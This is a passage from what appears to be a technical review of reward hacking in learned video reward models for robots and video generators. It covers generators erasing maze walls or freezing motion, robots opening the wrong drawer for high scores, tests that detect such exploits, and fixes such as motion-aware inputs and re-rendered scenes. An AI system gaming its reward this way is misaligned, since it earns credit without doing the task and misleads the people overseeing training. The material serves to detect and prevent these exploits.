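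Checking the path creates another opportunity to cheat. A generator can let the ball take the desired route by erasing a wall in later frames. Liu and colleagues therefore used a reward with three parts:

R = 0.3 · exact match + 0.5 · correct steps + 0.2 · maze fidelity

Exact match is 1 only if the whole path is correct. The second part is the share of steps completed correctly before the first mistake, so an unfinished solution still earns partial credit. Maze fidelity is the share of background pixels that stay nearly the same as in the first frame.

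Fidelity on regular mazes rose from 91.2% to 94.1% after training with this reward. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it fell from 94.1% to 73.0%, even though fidelity was part of the reward. Liu and colleagues do not explain this drop. Fidelity has a weight of only 0.2, so losing 21 points lowers the reward by about 0.04, which a generator can recover by getting 8% more of the steps right.

### Scoring the whole video

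Training on a VLM's scores does not always lead to reward hacking. *EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator to produce first-person videos from one image and an instruction, with an optional picture from another viewpoint. VLMs scored each complete clip on goal completion, scene consistency, plausibility of the sequence of events, and visual quality.

The score for reaching the goal compares the final state with a target image, so by itself it has the same weakness as any last-frame reward. A clip that showed the target image throughout could satisfy it without showing the action. The scores for scene consistency and the sequence of events let the reward penalize such a clip.

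The researchers also applied a similar training method to individual frames. They compared the results using Fréchet video distance (FVD), which measures how far the features of generated videos are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Reward training | FVD |
|---|---|
| None | 218.72 |
| Individual frames scored | 231.60 |
| Whole videos scored, but scores assigned to the wrong videos | 229.55 |
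| Whole videos scored | 182.25 |

Training on individual frame scores was worse than no reward training and about as bad as training on mismatched scores. Rewarding attractive frames apparently gave the model no useful guidance about how the video should unfold. However, FVD also measures visual realism, so the table does not show how much of the difference comes from motion.

Another measure compares movement in the generated video with movement in a real recording of the task. Its error fell from 3.92 to 2.83 after training on whole videos. The videos could still have lost some motion, since a clip with little movement can have a smaller error than one that moves in the wrong direction. But motion probably did not collapse, because people would be unlikely to give still clips high marks for completing the instruction. The average human rating for completion rose from 3.94 to 4.75 out of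 5, and the rating for smooth motion rose from 4.02 to 4.25.

When Shen and colleagues removed the reward terms that use the real recording's continuation, FVD was 188.94, still much better than without reward training. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on comparing the generated video with the real continuation.

### Which tricks a robot could copy

A robot can't edit its own frames, so it can't repeat a frame while the world keeps moving, erase an obstacle or begin with the task already done. It also can't add the faint patterns that a generator may learn from a reward model's gradient. The blurring and grid patterns in *CORE* are therefore a poor guide to what a robot would do.

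A robot can stand still, though, and a still robot in a still room produces nearly the same video as a frozen clip. Rewards for consistency or predictability could encourage this, and two of the robot reward models described earlier gave higher scores to videos with repeated frames. A robot gains less from this than a generator does, because it can only stop at a point it has reached. If it never moves, the camera keeps recording the unfinished task. A robot that trains on such a reward is more likely to stop partway, like the policies that hovered near the target to exploit a weaker version of SOLE-R1.

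The maze result applies most directly to robots. A robot can move smoothly and purposefully towards the wrong object without any control over the pixels, and the robots that opened the wrong drawer earned high rewards this way. In both cases the action looked right, but the reward model did not account for whether it matched the details of the task.

*IsoVRBench* shows that many reward models for generated clips are insensitive to frame order, but its scores carry over less well to robot reward models, which train on different videos and often see the same scene from a fixed camera. ReWiND's weak response to shuffled robot frames only hints at a similar problem.

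A robot policy is more like a video generator when it trains inside a learned simulator, as in *World-VLA-Loop*. The policy still chooses only movements, but a video model generates the frames that show their results. If certain movements make the simulator erase an obstacle or show an object in the gripper, the policy can learn to repeat them. Those movements fail on a real robot, where the obstacle is still there.

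## Tests that detect the problem and what each can show

The faults in the reward models became apparent only after training, when the robots opened the wrong drawer and the generators stopped producing motion. A developer can look for such faults earlier, starting with tests that need only the reward model and some videos. Tests on the policy's own attempts, before or during training, require more resources, but they use the kind of video that the reward model will have to score.

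### Tests on a frozen reward model

Once a reward model is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change, a developer can alter a video or its instruction, score the video again and compare the results. In the table, a failure is any result that points to a shortcut, such as high accuracy from a single frame.

| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | One image is enough for most of the accuracy | Whether the model uses the order of the other frames | Rescoring |
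| Shuffle | The score hardly depends on order in these clips | Whether the model follows events or only penalizes jumps | Rescoring clips with enough motion |
| Reversal | The score ignores direction or follows elapsed time | Whether the model uses motion or only the look of each frame | Rescoring clips of actions with a direction |
| Hold | The model gives still or slowed clips as much credit | Whether it accepts any motion, including the wrong one | Rescoring |
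| Background swap | The score depends on the setting | Reliance on objects, clothes or pose | Accurate masks or new recordings |
| Probe of internal features | A simple classifier cannot find the information there | Whether the score uses information that is present | Access to the model's activations |
| Instruction swap | The score ignores a detail of the instruction | Errors in details that nobody changed | Rescoring |
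| Matched executions | The model gives credit for a particular wrong behaviour | Wrong behaviours that nobody recorded | New recordings and labels |

A failure on the single-frame test matters only if the task needs more than one frame, which many goal-state tasks don't.

### Unnatural clips

A drop in score after shuffling may show only that the model penalizes abrupt jumps. To limit such problems in *IsoVRBench*, Li and colleagues set three conditions for a fair alteration. People must be able to see the change and prefer the original. The alteration must affect only the property under test. The altered clip must look like something a generator might produce, with no obvious artefact. Raters checked the first condition by comparing 45 pairs for each alteration and 8 control pairs that showed the same clip twice, and they called every control pair a tie. Shuffling meets the second condition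 well because it keeps every frame, but it can violate the third.

Varying the strength of an alteration gives more information than a single before-and-after comparison. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025), a study of human motion in generated videos, shuffled, reversed or replaced between 10% and 100% of the frames. Its score for temporal smoothness worsened as the share of altered frames grew, except when copies of the first frame replaced later ones, because identical neighbouring frames look perfectly smooth.

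A penalty for jumps would also grow with the amount of shuffling, so a useful control is a clip with some frames cut out, which has jumps but keeps its order. If this clip loses as much reward as the shuffled one, the shuffled clip's drop is weak evidence that the model uses order. A high score for a shuffled clip is easier to interpret, because the model should not give full credit if shuffling destroyed the event that the instruction describes.

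Even real sensitivity to frame order does not guarantee a useful reward. When longer pieces of real-robot video were out of order, VIPER's reward fell further than DiTaR's. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* then labeled the same 150 demonstrations with each reward model and trained a policy on each set of labels. The policy succeeded in 17% of 30 trials with VIPER's rewards and 83% with DiTaR's. ReWiND's reward had barely changed when nearby frames were shuffled, yet its policy succeeded in 43%.

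### Answers that survive a shuffle

An unchanged score is also ambiguous. As with the intact and broken egg, the frames may still show what happened first after shuffling, so a model could be right to give the same score. The test works better for actions that could happen in either direction, or for clips that people can no longer recognize after shuffling.

The test also needs enough clips. With the 105 questions that Sadhu and Cooper used, the 95% interval for one model's improvement extended about ten points either way. A test of that size can easily miss a modest advantage from having the frames in order.

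### Reversal and the clock

Reversing a video has a clear expected result only if the action has a direction. Wiping a table looks much the same backwards, and a reversed video of "open the drawer and close it again" still shows a drawer opening and then closing.

For progress models, developers can play a video of a successful attempt in reverse and check whether the progress estimates fall. This corrects a flaw in value-order correlation (VOC), which gave a clock a perfect score in RRM-Bench-1K. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), a report on a model for robots, gives VOC in both directions on a scale up to 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.4 forwards, but no general model scored above 76.3 in reverse. The RoboBrain model scored about 87 in both directions.

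Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, a benchmark with 35 tasks for two-armed robots, play a successful attempt forwards and then backwards as one continuous clip. Predicted progress should rise and then fall. Their metric averages the rank correlations for the two halves:

Cycle-VOC = (ρ_forward + ρ_backward) / 2

Here ρ_forward measures agreement with rising progress and ρ_backward with falling progress. A clock's output rises throughout, so it scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

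A model that scores each frame only by how closed the drawer looks would get a Cycle-VOC of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Cycle-VOC can therefore completely miss a static appearance shortcut, although it detects reliance on elapsed time.

Another metric in *RoboValue*, Memory-VOC, uses long attempts in which the robot returns to a similar-looking scene after completing more of the task. A model that uses only appearance gives both moments about the same progress, which lowers its score. A model that only tracks elapsed time still scores well, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because its progress estimates increase with time. The two metrics are therefore much more informative together.

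Neither metric is enough to tell whether a model recognizes real setbacks, such as a dropped cup. Liu and colleagues note that a reversed recording may show something a robot could not physically do.

### Holds and borrowed motion

The result of a hold test can depend on which frames repeat. In their study of video editing, Li and colleagues tried several ways of suppressing motion besides the evenly spaced holds of the motion ladder. VideoScore preferred the original clip only 40% of the time when the altered clip had one frozen segment, 48% when it had short bursts of freezing, and 74% when its motion was weakened. A developer who tested only weakened motion might conclude that the model was reasonably sensitive to lost motion.

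A reward model could also pass every hold test by rewarding movement of any kind. To check for this, Li and colleagues edited clips to give them the motion of an unrelated video. Human raters preferred the original in every vote. VideoReward matched the raters' majority in 63% of these comparisons and VideoScore in 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### New backgrounds

Testing a reward model by swapping backgrounds requires two comparisons. A successful attempt should keep its score when the setting changes, and a failed attempt should not score higher when placed in a setting that usually accompanies success. The test can easily go wrong, as it did with the SCUBA videos for action classifiers, where patches of the old background left around a person revealed the action.

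Re-recording the task in another place avoids the problem of imperfect masks. Liu and colleagues varied scene appearance, lighting and clutter, and changed the robot in separate recordings. The weaknesses they found in the standard setting persisted under both changes.

Before passing a stable model, the developer also has to check that it still separates successes from failures in each setting, because a model that gives every video a score of 0.5 would be perfectly stable.

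### Probes of internal features

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. It can help locate a fault inside the model when scores show only that the fault exists. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish original clips from versions with repeated frames, using features from just before the output of a reward model for video editing. They tested the probe on source videos that were not in its training data.

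A linear classifier was right 96.2% of the time for fully frozen clips but only 52.9% for each of the two milder holds, barely better than guessing. The features it used therefore either lacked information about mild holds or contained it in a form that a linear classifier could not use. Training the reward model further without a separate motion input did not help. It then preferred the original clip to the mildest hold only 47% of the time.

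A successful probe is weaker evidence because, even if it can identify frozen clips, the reward model might ignore that information when calculating its score.

### Correct and look-alike executions

Altered recordings of good behaviour are easy to make, but a reward model will also have to score the bad behaviour a policy produces. The most direct test therefore compares real attempts that look similar but differ in whether they succeed. The contrast suites in RRM-Bench-1K do this with naturally occurring failures.

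Liu and colleagues made such comparisons deliberately by having human operators control the robots and record three continuations of the same initial mistake. The robot carries on without correcting the mistake in one recording, corrects it in another, and tries but fails to correct it in the third. Progress scores should fall at the mistake in all three. They should rise during either attempt at correction, then keep rising if it works and fall if it doesn't. A model passes a recording only if its score moves in the expected direction at every stage. A model whose scores moved up or down at random would pass about one recording in six.

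Models that followed ordinary progress well often did badly at reasoning about failure and recovery. Among models tested without examples of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest combined score for monitoring progress, 90.0, but scored 12.8 for failure and recovery. Flora had the highest score in that category, 15.6, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored −2.2. The two categories combine different metrics, so the gap between 90.0 and 12.8 does not measure how much harder one skill is than the other, but a good result in one category is little evidence of a good result in the other.

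Swapping the instruction takes less work and also tests whether a reward model responds to the details of a task. Liu and colleagues keep a successful video unchanged and alter the object, action, placement or constraint in its instruction. The score should rise more under the correct instruction than under any altered one. Robometer would often fail this test on the drawer task, where videos of the middle drawer scored higher on average when the instruction named another drawer.

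The developer should use the same prompt, frame rate and cameras in these tests as in training. Liang and colleagues found that how a model is queried changes what it detects. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two frames at a time, it found 36% of the moments when progress fell, and 33% of the falls it reported were real. When it received the whole sequence, it found 24% of those moments, but 74% of the falls it reported were real.

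### Why overall accuracy hides the fault

Developers often judge a success detector by its overall AUROC. This figure is an average over different kinds of failure, weighted by how common each is. With wrong-object failures *W* and other failures *N*,

AUROC = λ · AUROC_W + (1 − λ) · AUROC_N

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object.

Luo and colleagues applied this formula to the starting policy in the *CriticHack* drawer task. Its 512 attempts comprised 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so

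λ = 72 / (72 + 352) ≈ 0.17

Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures and 0.914 for successes against the rest. The overall figure is therefore

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Wrong-object failures have little weight in Robometer's overall AUROC. It would have risen only to about 0.93 if Robometer had ranked every success above every wrong-object failure, and would still have been 0.76 if it had ranked them all below.

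A reward model can have a high overall AUROC even when it tends to score a wrong behaviour above the correct one. In a study with another starting policy, Luo and colleagues pooled attempts from before and during training. Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 overall but 0.372 for successes against wrong-object failures, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

Reporting the AUROC separately for each kind of failure fixes this, but it requires labels that distinguish the kinds that matter rather than a single "failure" label.

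### A check before training

A poor AUROC for one kind of failure does not reveal whether training will make that failure more common. The reweighting rule described earlier supplies a more direct test, since weak optimization increases outcomes that score better than the attempts they compete with. Luo and colleagues turn the rule into four steps:

1. Run the initial policy on the starting conditions used for evaluation.
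2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object attempts have a higher average score than their competitors.

The same method works for other undesirable outcomes if the labels distinguish them. Luo and colleagues tested it in nine studies. The table gives the average scores before training and the percentage of attempts that involved the wrong object before and after training. "Repaired" means the researchers had changed the images that Robometer scored so as to remove the credit for moving the wrong object.

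| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Competitors' score | Prediction | Wrong-object attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase* | 14 → 25 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase | 14 → 26 |
| Drawer, Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase | 14 → 25 |
| Drawer, another starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase* | 17 → 20 |
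| Drawer, repaired Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase | 14 → 16 |
| Stacking, target first, similar decoy, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20 → 69 |
| Stacking, target second, similar decoy, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18 → 0 |
| Stacking, target first, both decoys, Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18 → 0 |
| Stacking, target first, similar decoy, repaired Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase | 20 → 0 |

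All nine predictions were correct. The researchers made seven before training and two afterwards, which are marked with an asterisk. They counted an increase only if training on the learned reward produced more wrong-object attempts than training on the true outcome. The prediction of no increase for the repaired drawer reward therefore counts as correct, because the rate rose by about two points with either reward.

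Nine out of nine is a strong record, but the studies are closely related. They cover two tasks, and eight of the nine studies use Robometer's scores or a repaired version of them. The same researchers devised the check and designed the tasks.

The hardest part of the check is deciding which attempts compete with each other. In the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer could replace any other outcome, so the researchers compared it with the average over all attempts. In the stacking task, they swapped the cubes and found that the starting policy mostly kept choosing the same position, so the wrong stack mainly competed with the right one. With the target in the second position, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, well above the overall average of 0.34. Comparing them with all attempts would have predicted that wrong stacks would increase, but training eliminated them.

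The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Luo and colleagues also estimated the size of each change by reweighting the initial attempts until their average reward matched the level reached in training. For the first drawer policy, they predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, but the actual rise was 10.2 over eight runs. For the other starting policy, the estimate for wrong-object failures was almost exact, but success rose by 8.4 points instead of the predicted 4.1. Strong optimization makes prediction harder because it favours outcomes with the highest individual scores, even if their average score is low.

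The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A program can label the attempts in a simulator, and a person can label those of a real robot by watching the videos. In the 120 real attempts by the starting policy, wrong-object failures scored far above the overall average of 0.10, so the check predicted that these failures would increase on real video too.

The test's main limitation is that it misses behaviour that the initial policy never shows but that training may create. It can also miss rare behaviour. If the policy does something in 0.5% of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰, or 45%, with 120 attempts and 92% with 512. A developer can partly make up for this by recording plausible exploits by hand and scoring them. A high score would be a warning, but it would not show how likely the policy is to find the exploit.

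### Monitoring during training

Schroeder and colleagues compared perceived and true success for SOLE-R1. This comparison is useful throughout training because a widening gap between the two suggests that the policy has found an exploit.

A small gap between estimated and true success is less reassuring. In the main drawer experiment, Robometer's average estimate of success rose from about 0.32 to 0.46 while the true success rate rose from 17% to 27%. The gap grew only from 15 to 18 percentage points, although wrong-object failures rose by 11 points. The rise in true success matched most of the rise in the estimate, which concealed the increase in these failures.

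The developer therefore needs to measure specific outcomes without using the reward model. In simulation, the developer can check the positions of the objects. On a real robot, the measurements can come from sensors or from people who do not see the reward. It helps to count an unwanted effect even when the task succeeds. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points, but the share of all attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 15.7 points, because some attempts opened both drawers and counted as successes.

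Stopping early would not have avoided the problem. For the other drawer policy, Luo and colleagues measured outcomes at four checkpoints:

| Training iteration | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Both outcomes rose at every checkpoint, but such small changes are hard to detect early. Even at iteration 40, with five training runs and 512 starting conditions, the 3.8-point increase had a 95% interval of about three points on either side. Detection is even harder on real robots. In a smaller experiment with 40 trials per policy, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5%, but the interval for the difference included zero.

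Watching the highest-scoring videos can reveal an exploit with much less work. Luo and colleagues used Robometer's score to rank 20,992 attempts from the study with the other starting policy. Wrong-object failures made up 17% of the attempts but 13 of the top 16 and 156 of the top 256, so watching the top 16 videos would have been enough to see the problem.

The audit works best when the wrong behaviour earns the highest scores. With the first starting policy, successes scored slightly higher on average than wrong-object failures, so the top videos might have looked mostly fine while both outcomes became more common. The developer should therefore also watch a random sample of videos with fairly high scores. A second camera also helps, because a person watching only the view given to the reward model can make the same mistake, as happened with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp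 an object.

### A protocol for one order-dependent task

Suppose a robot has to switch off a blender and then lift its lid. If it does them in the opposite order, the final frame looks the same, but the blades were running while the lid was up.

The developer attaches a power meter to the blender and a contact sensor to the lid. Both devices timestamp their readings, and the reward model receives neither signal. An attempt is a success if the power stops before the lid opens. It is a wrong-order failure if the lid opens while the blender is running, whatever happens later. Any other attempt is a different kind of failure.

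To test the frozen reward model, a person controls the robot and records 40 pairs of attempts from the same starting position. Each pair has one attempt in the correct order and one in the dangerous order. The model should score the correct attempt higher. A model scoring at random would do so in 27 or more pairs only about 2% of the time, so 27 pairs would be evidence that the model can distinguish the two orders. That result would still be poor for training, because the dangerous attempt would earn at least as much reward in the other 13 pairs.

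The developer also reverses the correct videos, so that the lid closes before the hand touches the switch, and these should score low. A clip that only repeats the final frame should not get full marks, because it shows neither action. If it gets full marks, the model is probably scoring the ending. Swapping the instruction to "lift the lid, then switch off the blender" should lower the score of a video that was correct under the original instruction.

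Shuffling the frames is less useful here because a single frame showing the robot's finger on the switch beside an open lid is enough to reveal the wrong order. That frame is good evidence for the model to use, and it is still in the video after shuffling.

**Check the initial policy.** The developer runs the policy 300 times and scores each video with the prompt and frame rate planned for training:

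| Outcome | Attempts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 45 | 0.70 |
| Wrong order | 30 | 0.66 |
| Other failure | 225 | 0.20 |
| All attempts | 300 | 0.32 |

Suppose the AUROC is 0.55 for successes against wrong-order failures and 0.95 for successes against other failures. Wrong-order attempts make up 12% of failures, so the overall AUROC is 0.12 × 0.55 + 0.88 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. The reward model fails the check despite this high overall AUROC. Wrong-order attempts score 0.66, far above the average of 0.32, and most of the attempts they could replace are low-scoring failures.

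If the policy already completed both steps every time and varied only their order, the right comparison would be with successes, and the check would predict a decrease because 0.66 is lower than 0.70. The developer would have to look at how the policy fails before choosing a comparison.

**Monitoring the policy.** If a corrected reward model passes the check, training can begin. At fixed intervals, the developer runs the policy from the same starting conditions, records all three outcomes from the sensors, and watches the 16 highest-scoring videos and a random sample of other high-scoring ones. If the wrong-order rate starts at 10%, comparing 120 attempts before training with 120 afterwards gives about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 13 percentage points. Comparing 500 with 500 gives about the same chance of detecting a rise of 6 percentage points. Because running blades can injure someone,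 the developer should set a stopping rule that takes effect after fewer wrong-order attempts than are needed to prove a trend.

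## Changing the reward so that appearance is not enough

If a reward model fails these tests, developers can change its training videos, its inputs, or the procedure that turns its output into a reward, but each change blocks only some exploits.

### Rewound and reversed videos

Like ReWiND, SOLE-R1 learns about lost progress partly from demonstrations that run backwards in places. Schroeder and colleagues pick a moment in an expert recording and then play the preceding frames backwards. Each frame keeps its original progress label, (t − 1)/(T − 1), where *t* is its position in the original recording of *T* frames. If playback reverses after the seventh frame of an 11-frame recording, the labels around that point are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

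A frame has the same label in both directions, so a model can predict these labels from the frame's appearance, though not from elapsed time alone. Rewinding therefore discourages reliance on elapsed time but not on static appearance. This fits the earlier finding that shuffling nearby frames barely changed ReWiND's reward.

Rewound failures also look unnatural, since a dropped cup does not retrace its path. Schroeder and colleagues generate more realistic failures in a simulator by interrupting an expert attempt with random movements, then either ending it or guiding the robot back to the expert's path. They compute progress labels from the distances between the gripper and the object and between the object and its goal. If the cup falls away from its goal, the label drops regardless of how the fall looks on camera. But these labels still give some credit to a gripper that only hovers near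 the object.

As the earlier comparison of SOLE-R1's versions showed, the model was easier to exploit when it was trained on reversed videos without these simulated failures. Leaving out its general training in spatial and temporal reasoning had the same effect. When Schroeder and colleagues trained the model to give a progress value without written reasoning, its rewards became flatter and noisier, and policies failed mostly because they had too little to learn from.

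### Training on shuffled and held clips

Li and colleagues also made 160,000 training pairs for *IsoVRBench*, 20,000 for each of the benchmark's eight alterations. The original clip is always the preferred one, so the pairs need no human labeling. They trained one reward model, IsoVRM-Q2, on these pairs alone. They trained another, IsoVRM-VR, starting from VideoReward, which had already learned from human choices.

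On shuffled clips made from new prompts, the two models reached 84.9% and 89.5% accuracy, against 60.8% for VideoReward. This doesn't prove that they follow events, because the training and test clips had the same kinds of alteration, and a model that had learned only to penalize the jumps between segments would do well on both. A smooth clip of the wrong action, such as a drawer closing when the prompt says it opens, would be a better test.

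Some of what the models learned carries over to ordinary videos. The table shows how often they agreed with human choices on two benchmarks of unaltered clips, and how a generator, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, performed after training with each reward model. "Human wins" is the share of comparisons that each resulting generator won against the other two.

| Reward model | Agreement on VBench-2.0 (%) | Agreement on GenAI-Bench (%) | Generator's VBench-2.0 score | Human wins (%) |
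|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 56.3 | 69.9 | 49.0 | 43.3 |
| IsoVRM-Q2 | 60.1 | 67.9 | 49.8 | 55.4 |
| IsoVRM-VR | 63.5 | 68.2 | 51.5 | 51.2 |

The generator scored 47.3 before this training. Both new reward models led to better generators than VideoReward did, although the best one differed between human evaluation and the benchmark. The improvement may have little to do with frame order. In five of the eight alterations, both clips come from the same generator, so a model can't choose between them by recognizing a generator's style. Li and colleagues found that these five accounted for most of the benefit on human-labelled benchmarks. The results measure overall quality and don't test whether the generator shows events in the right order.

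### Adding motion to the input

More training data may not help if the model's features contain little information about motion. In their study of video editing, Li and colleagues gave a reward model that information directly. Alongside the source and edited videos, it receives the difference between each frame and the next:

Δ_t = tanh(x_{t+1} − x_t)

Here *x* is the colour value of each pixel, and tanh limits the effect of large changes. In a hold-2 clip, which shows every second frame twice, every other difference is exactly zero, so the clip is easy to recognize.

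The researchers then trained the model to prefer real edits to frozen and held versions of them. This could have taught it to reward any movement, so they added clips with fake motion, in which they shifted each frame by up to six pixels and rotated it by up to two degrees, independently of the other frames. Another term in the training objective kept the model's scores on ordinary edits correlated with those of the original model, which had learned from human ratings.

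They tested what happened without each component. The last column is the rank correlation with human ratings of edit quality.

| Version | Prefers real edit to hold-2 (%) | Prefers real edit to fake motion (%) | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 100 | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47 | 67 | 0.56 |
| Without fake-motion clips | 100 | 53 | 0.49 |
| Without the link to the original scores | 87 | 100 | 0.40 |

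Each component fixes a different problem. Without frame differences, the model could not detect mild holds even though it had been trained on them. Without the fake-motion clips, it detected the holds but was close to chance at telling real motion from jitter.

On the motion ladder, the complete model never gave its highest score to a clip with reduced motion, whereas the composite reward did so in 97% of cases. On alterations that were not in its training data, the complete model scored the real edit above clips with one frozen segment 91% of the time and above clips with weakened motion 95% of the time. On clips with motion borrowed from another video, it matched the majority of human raters 77% of the time.

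The motion-aware reward also preserved motion during training. On UniVideo test clips with genuine motion, motion rose by 1%, compared with a 61% drop under the composite reward. On CogVideoX-2b, it rose by 9%, compared with a 42% drop under VideoScore. However, the measured match between the frames and the instruction did not improve on UniVideo, while the composite reward raised it slightly. The UniVideo result therefore shows that the motion-aware reward prevented motion collapse, but not that it made the edits better.

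None of its altered training clips showed natural motion in the wrong direction or order. A robot that moves smoothly to the wrong drawer also produces normal frame differences, so this fix would not prevent that error.

### Rewarding changes that matter to the task

Frame differences also include changes caused by a moving shadow or a shaking camera. DiTaR, the method in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, is designed to separate these changes from those that matter to the task.

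DiTaR trains a network to reconstruct the later part of a short clip in two stages. In the first stage, the network receives the start of the clip, the instruction and a small set of numbers that summarize the rest. Because the instruction already describes the task, training pushes the summary to store whatever the instruction leaves out, such as lighting. In the second stage, DiTaR freezes this part of the network and removes the instruction. A new summary must now capture the information from the video that the instruction used to supply, and DiTaR uses this summary to compute the reward.

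Another network learns how the task summary usually develops, given the instruction and recent frames. Its prediction error *e* measures how unusual the current movement is for the task. The reward is the change in a score based on this error:

r_t = exp(−e_t) − exp(−e_{t−Δt})

If the error falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the score rises from 0.37 to 0.61 and the reward is 0.24. If the score stays the same, the reward is zero before rescaling, so a policy can't collect reward just by holding a high-scoring pose.

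The researchers compared reward models on 12 simulated tasks from MetaWorld and four from ManiSkill. In every run, the policy also received a sparse true reward from the simulator and a bonus for exploring.

| Reward added to the true reward | MetaWorld success (%) | ManiSkill success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1 | 30.8 |
| VIPER | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| ReWiND | 65.2 | 55.0 |
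| DiTaR | 94.3 | 87.5 |

The three older rewards lowered success in five of six comparisons, even though the true reward was also available to correct them. Training on rewound videos helped ReWiND on MetaWorld, but ReWiND still lowered success on ManiSkill.

DiTaR's large lead may come partly from its training data, since it trained on a large mixture of robot videos while its rivals trained only on expert videos of the test tasks. But separating task information clearly mattered, because average success on MetaWorld fell to 67.2% without it. Rewarding the score itself instead of its change slowed learning on several tasks, though it made little difference on a dial-turning task.

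The experiments do not show how well DiTaR would work as the only reward. A policy that exploited DiTaR without finishing the task would have missed the true reward for finishing it, which made exploits less worthwhile. The real-robot experiment did not test this either. Its policy learned from a fixed set of demonstrations, so it could not try new behaviour and see how DiTaR scored it.

### Putting the other objects back

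Robots in *CriticHack* earned high scores for opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues removed this incentive without retraining the reward model. After each simulated attempt, they copied the simulator's state and returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position. They then rendered new images for Robometer to score. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show the upper drawer back where it started, so the robot appears to have made little progress.

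The changes below come from drawer policies with the same starting point:

| Reward | Success (points) | Wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, original images | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With re-rendered images, Robometer worked about as well as the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where the robot had learned from Robometer's reward to take the decoy, training with re-rendered images eliminated the wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

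The improvement carried over to a real robot. Policies trained in simulation with re-rendered images opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original images. Success rates were similar, at 18.3% and 17.5% respectively. The interval around the 13.4-point difference in wrong-drawer failures extends about ten points in each direction, and the policies trained on re-rendered images were tested after the others instead of alternating with them.

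To check that the reset caused the improvement, Luo and colleagues rendered the final state again without moving anything. Wrong-object failures increased in both tasks, as they had with the original images. Two simpler repairs failed. Giving no reward whenever the robot moved an object the instruction didn't name penalized many successes, because the robot often nudged other drawers while opening the right one. Subtracting the score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer still left wrong-object failures ranked above successes.

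Training a separate success classifier on the simulator's outcome labels raised success without increasing wrong-object failures, but developers would need labels for each task. Re-rendering needs no labels, though it requires a simulator that can reset individual objects during training.

Re-rendering only addresses wrong objects. It would not detect a robot that lifts a blender's lid before switching the blender off, since both objects are part of the instruction. It could also hide damage. If a robot knocks over a vase not mentioned in the instruction, the vase appears upright in the re-rendered video that Robometer scores. The developer would need a separate penalty for such side effects.

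### More cameras and stricter thresholds

A second camera makes it harder for a policy to produce a misleading view, such as one in which the gripper only seems to hold an object. On recorded robot videos, extra views helped GPT-6.1 Sol but not Flora-Rewarder, so they are useful only if the reward model can combine them. None of the policy-training experiments described above tested whether adding cameras to the reward model reduces exploitation. Even with perfect views, a reward model that ignores which drawer the instruction names would reward opening the wrong one.

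A stricter threshold reduces the number of failures that earn a reward. In *VLAW*, Guo and colleagues ask a VLM whether an attempt succeeded and accept it only if

P("yes") > α

Raising the threshold α makes the reward stricter, which reportedly greatly reduced false positives among attempts generated by a learned simulator. The whole method raised success on a real robot by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, but it also retrained the VLM on labelled attempts and improved the simulator, so this figure does not measure the effect of the threshold alone.

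A threshold can't help if the reward model scores failures higher than successes. In one set of drawer attempts, Robometer's published threshold of 0.6 accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. The first *CriticHack* drawer policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. If the same acceptance rates applied to it, accepted successes would make up 0.73 × 17.2 ≈ 12.6% of all attempts and accepted wrong-object failures 0.89 × 14.1 ≈ 12.5%. A policy trained on the accepted attempts would learn from about as many examples of opening the wrong drawer as the right one.

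*VLAW* also shows why it helps to train a learned simulator on real failures. Guo and colleagues replayed a robot's recorded movements in the simulator. After training only on expert attempts, the simulator showed success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. After training on the policy's own attempts as well, it did so in only one. The VLM then had fewer false successes to filter out.

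### Combining several rewards

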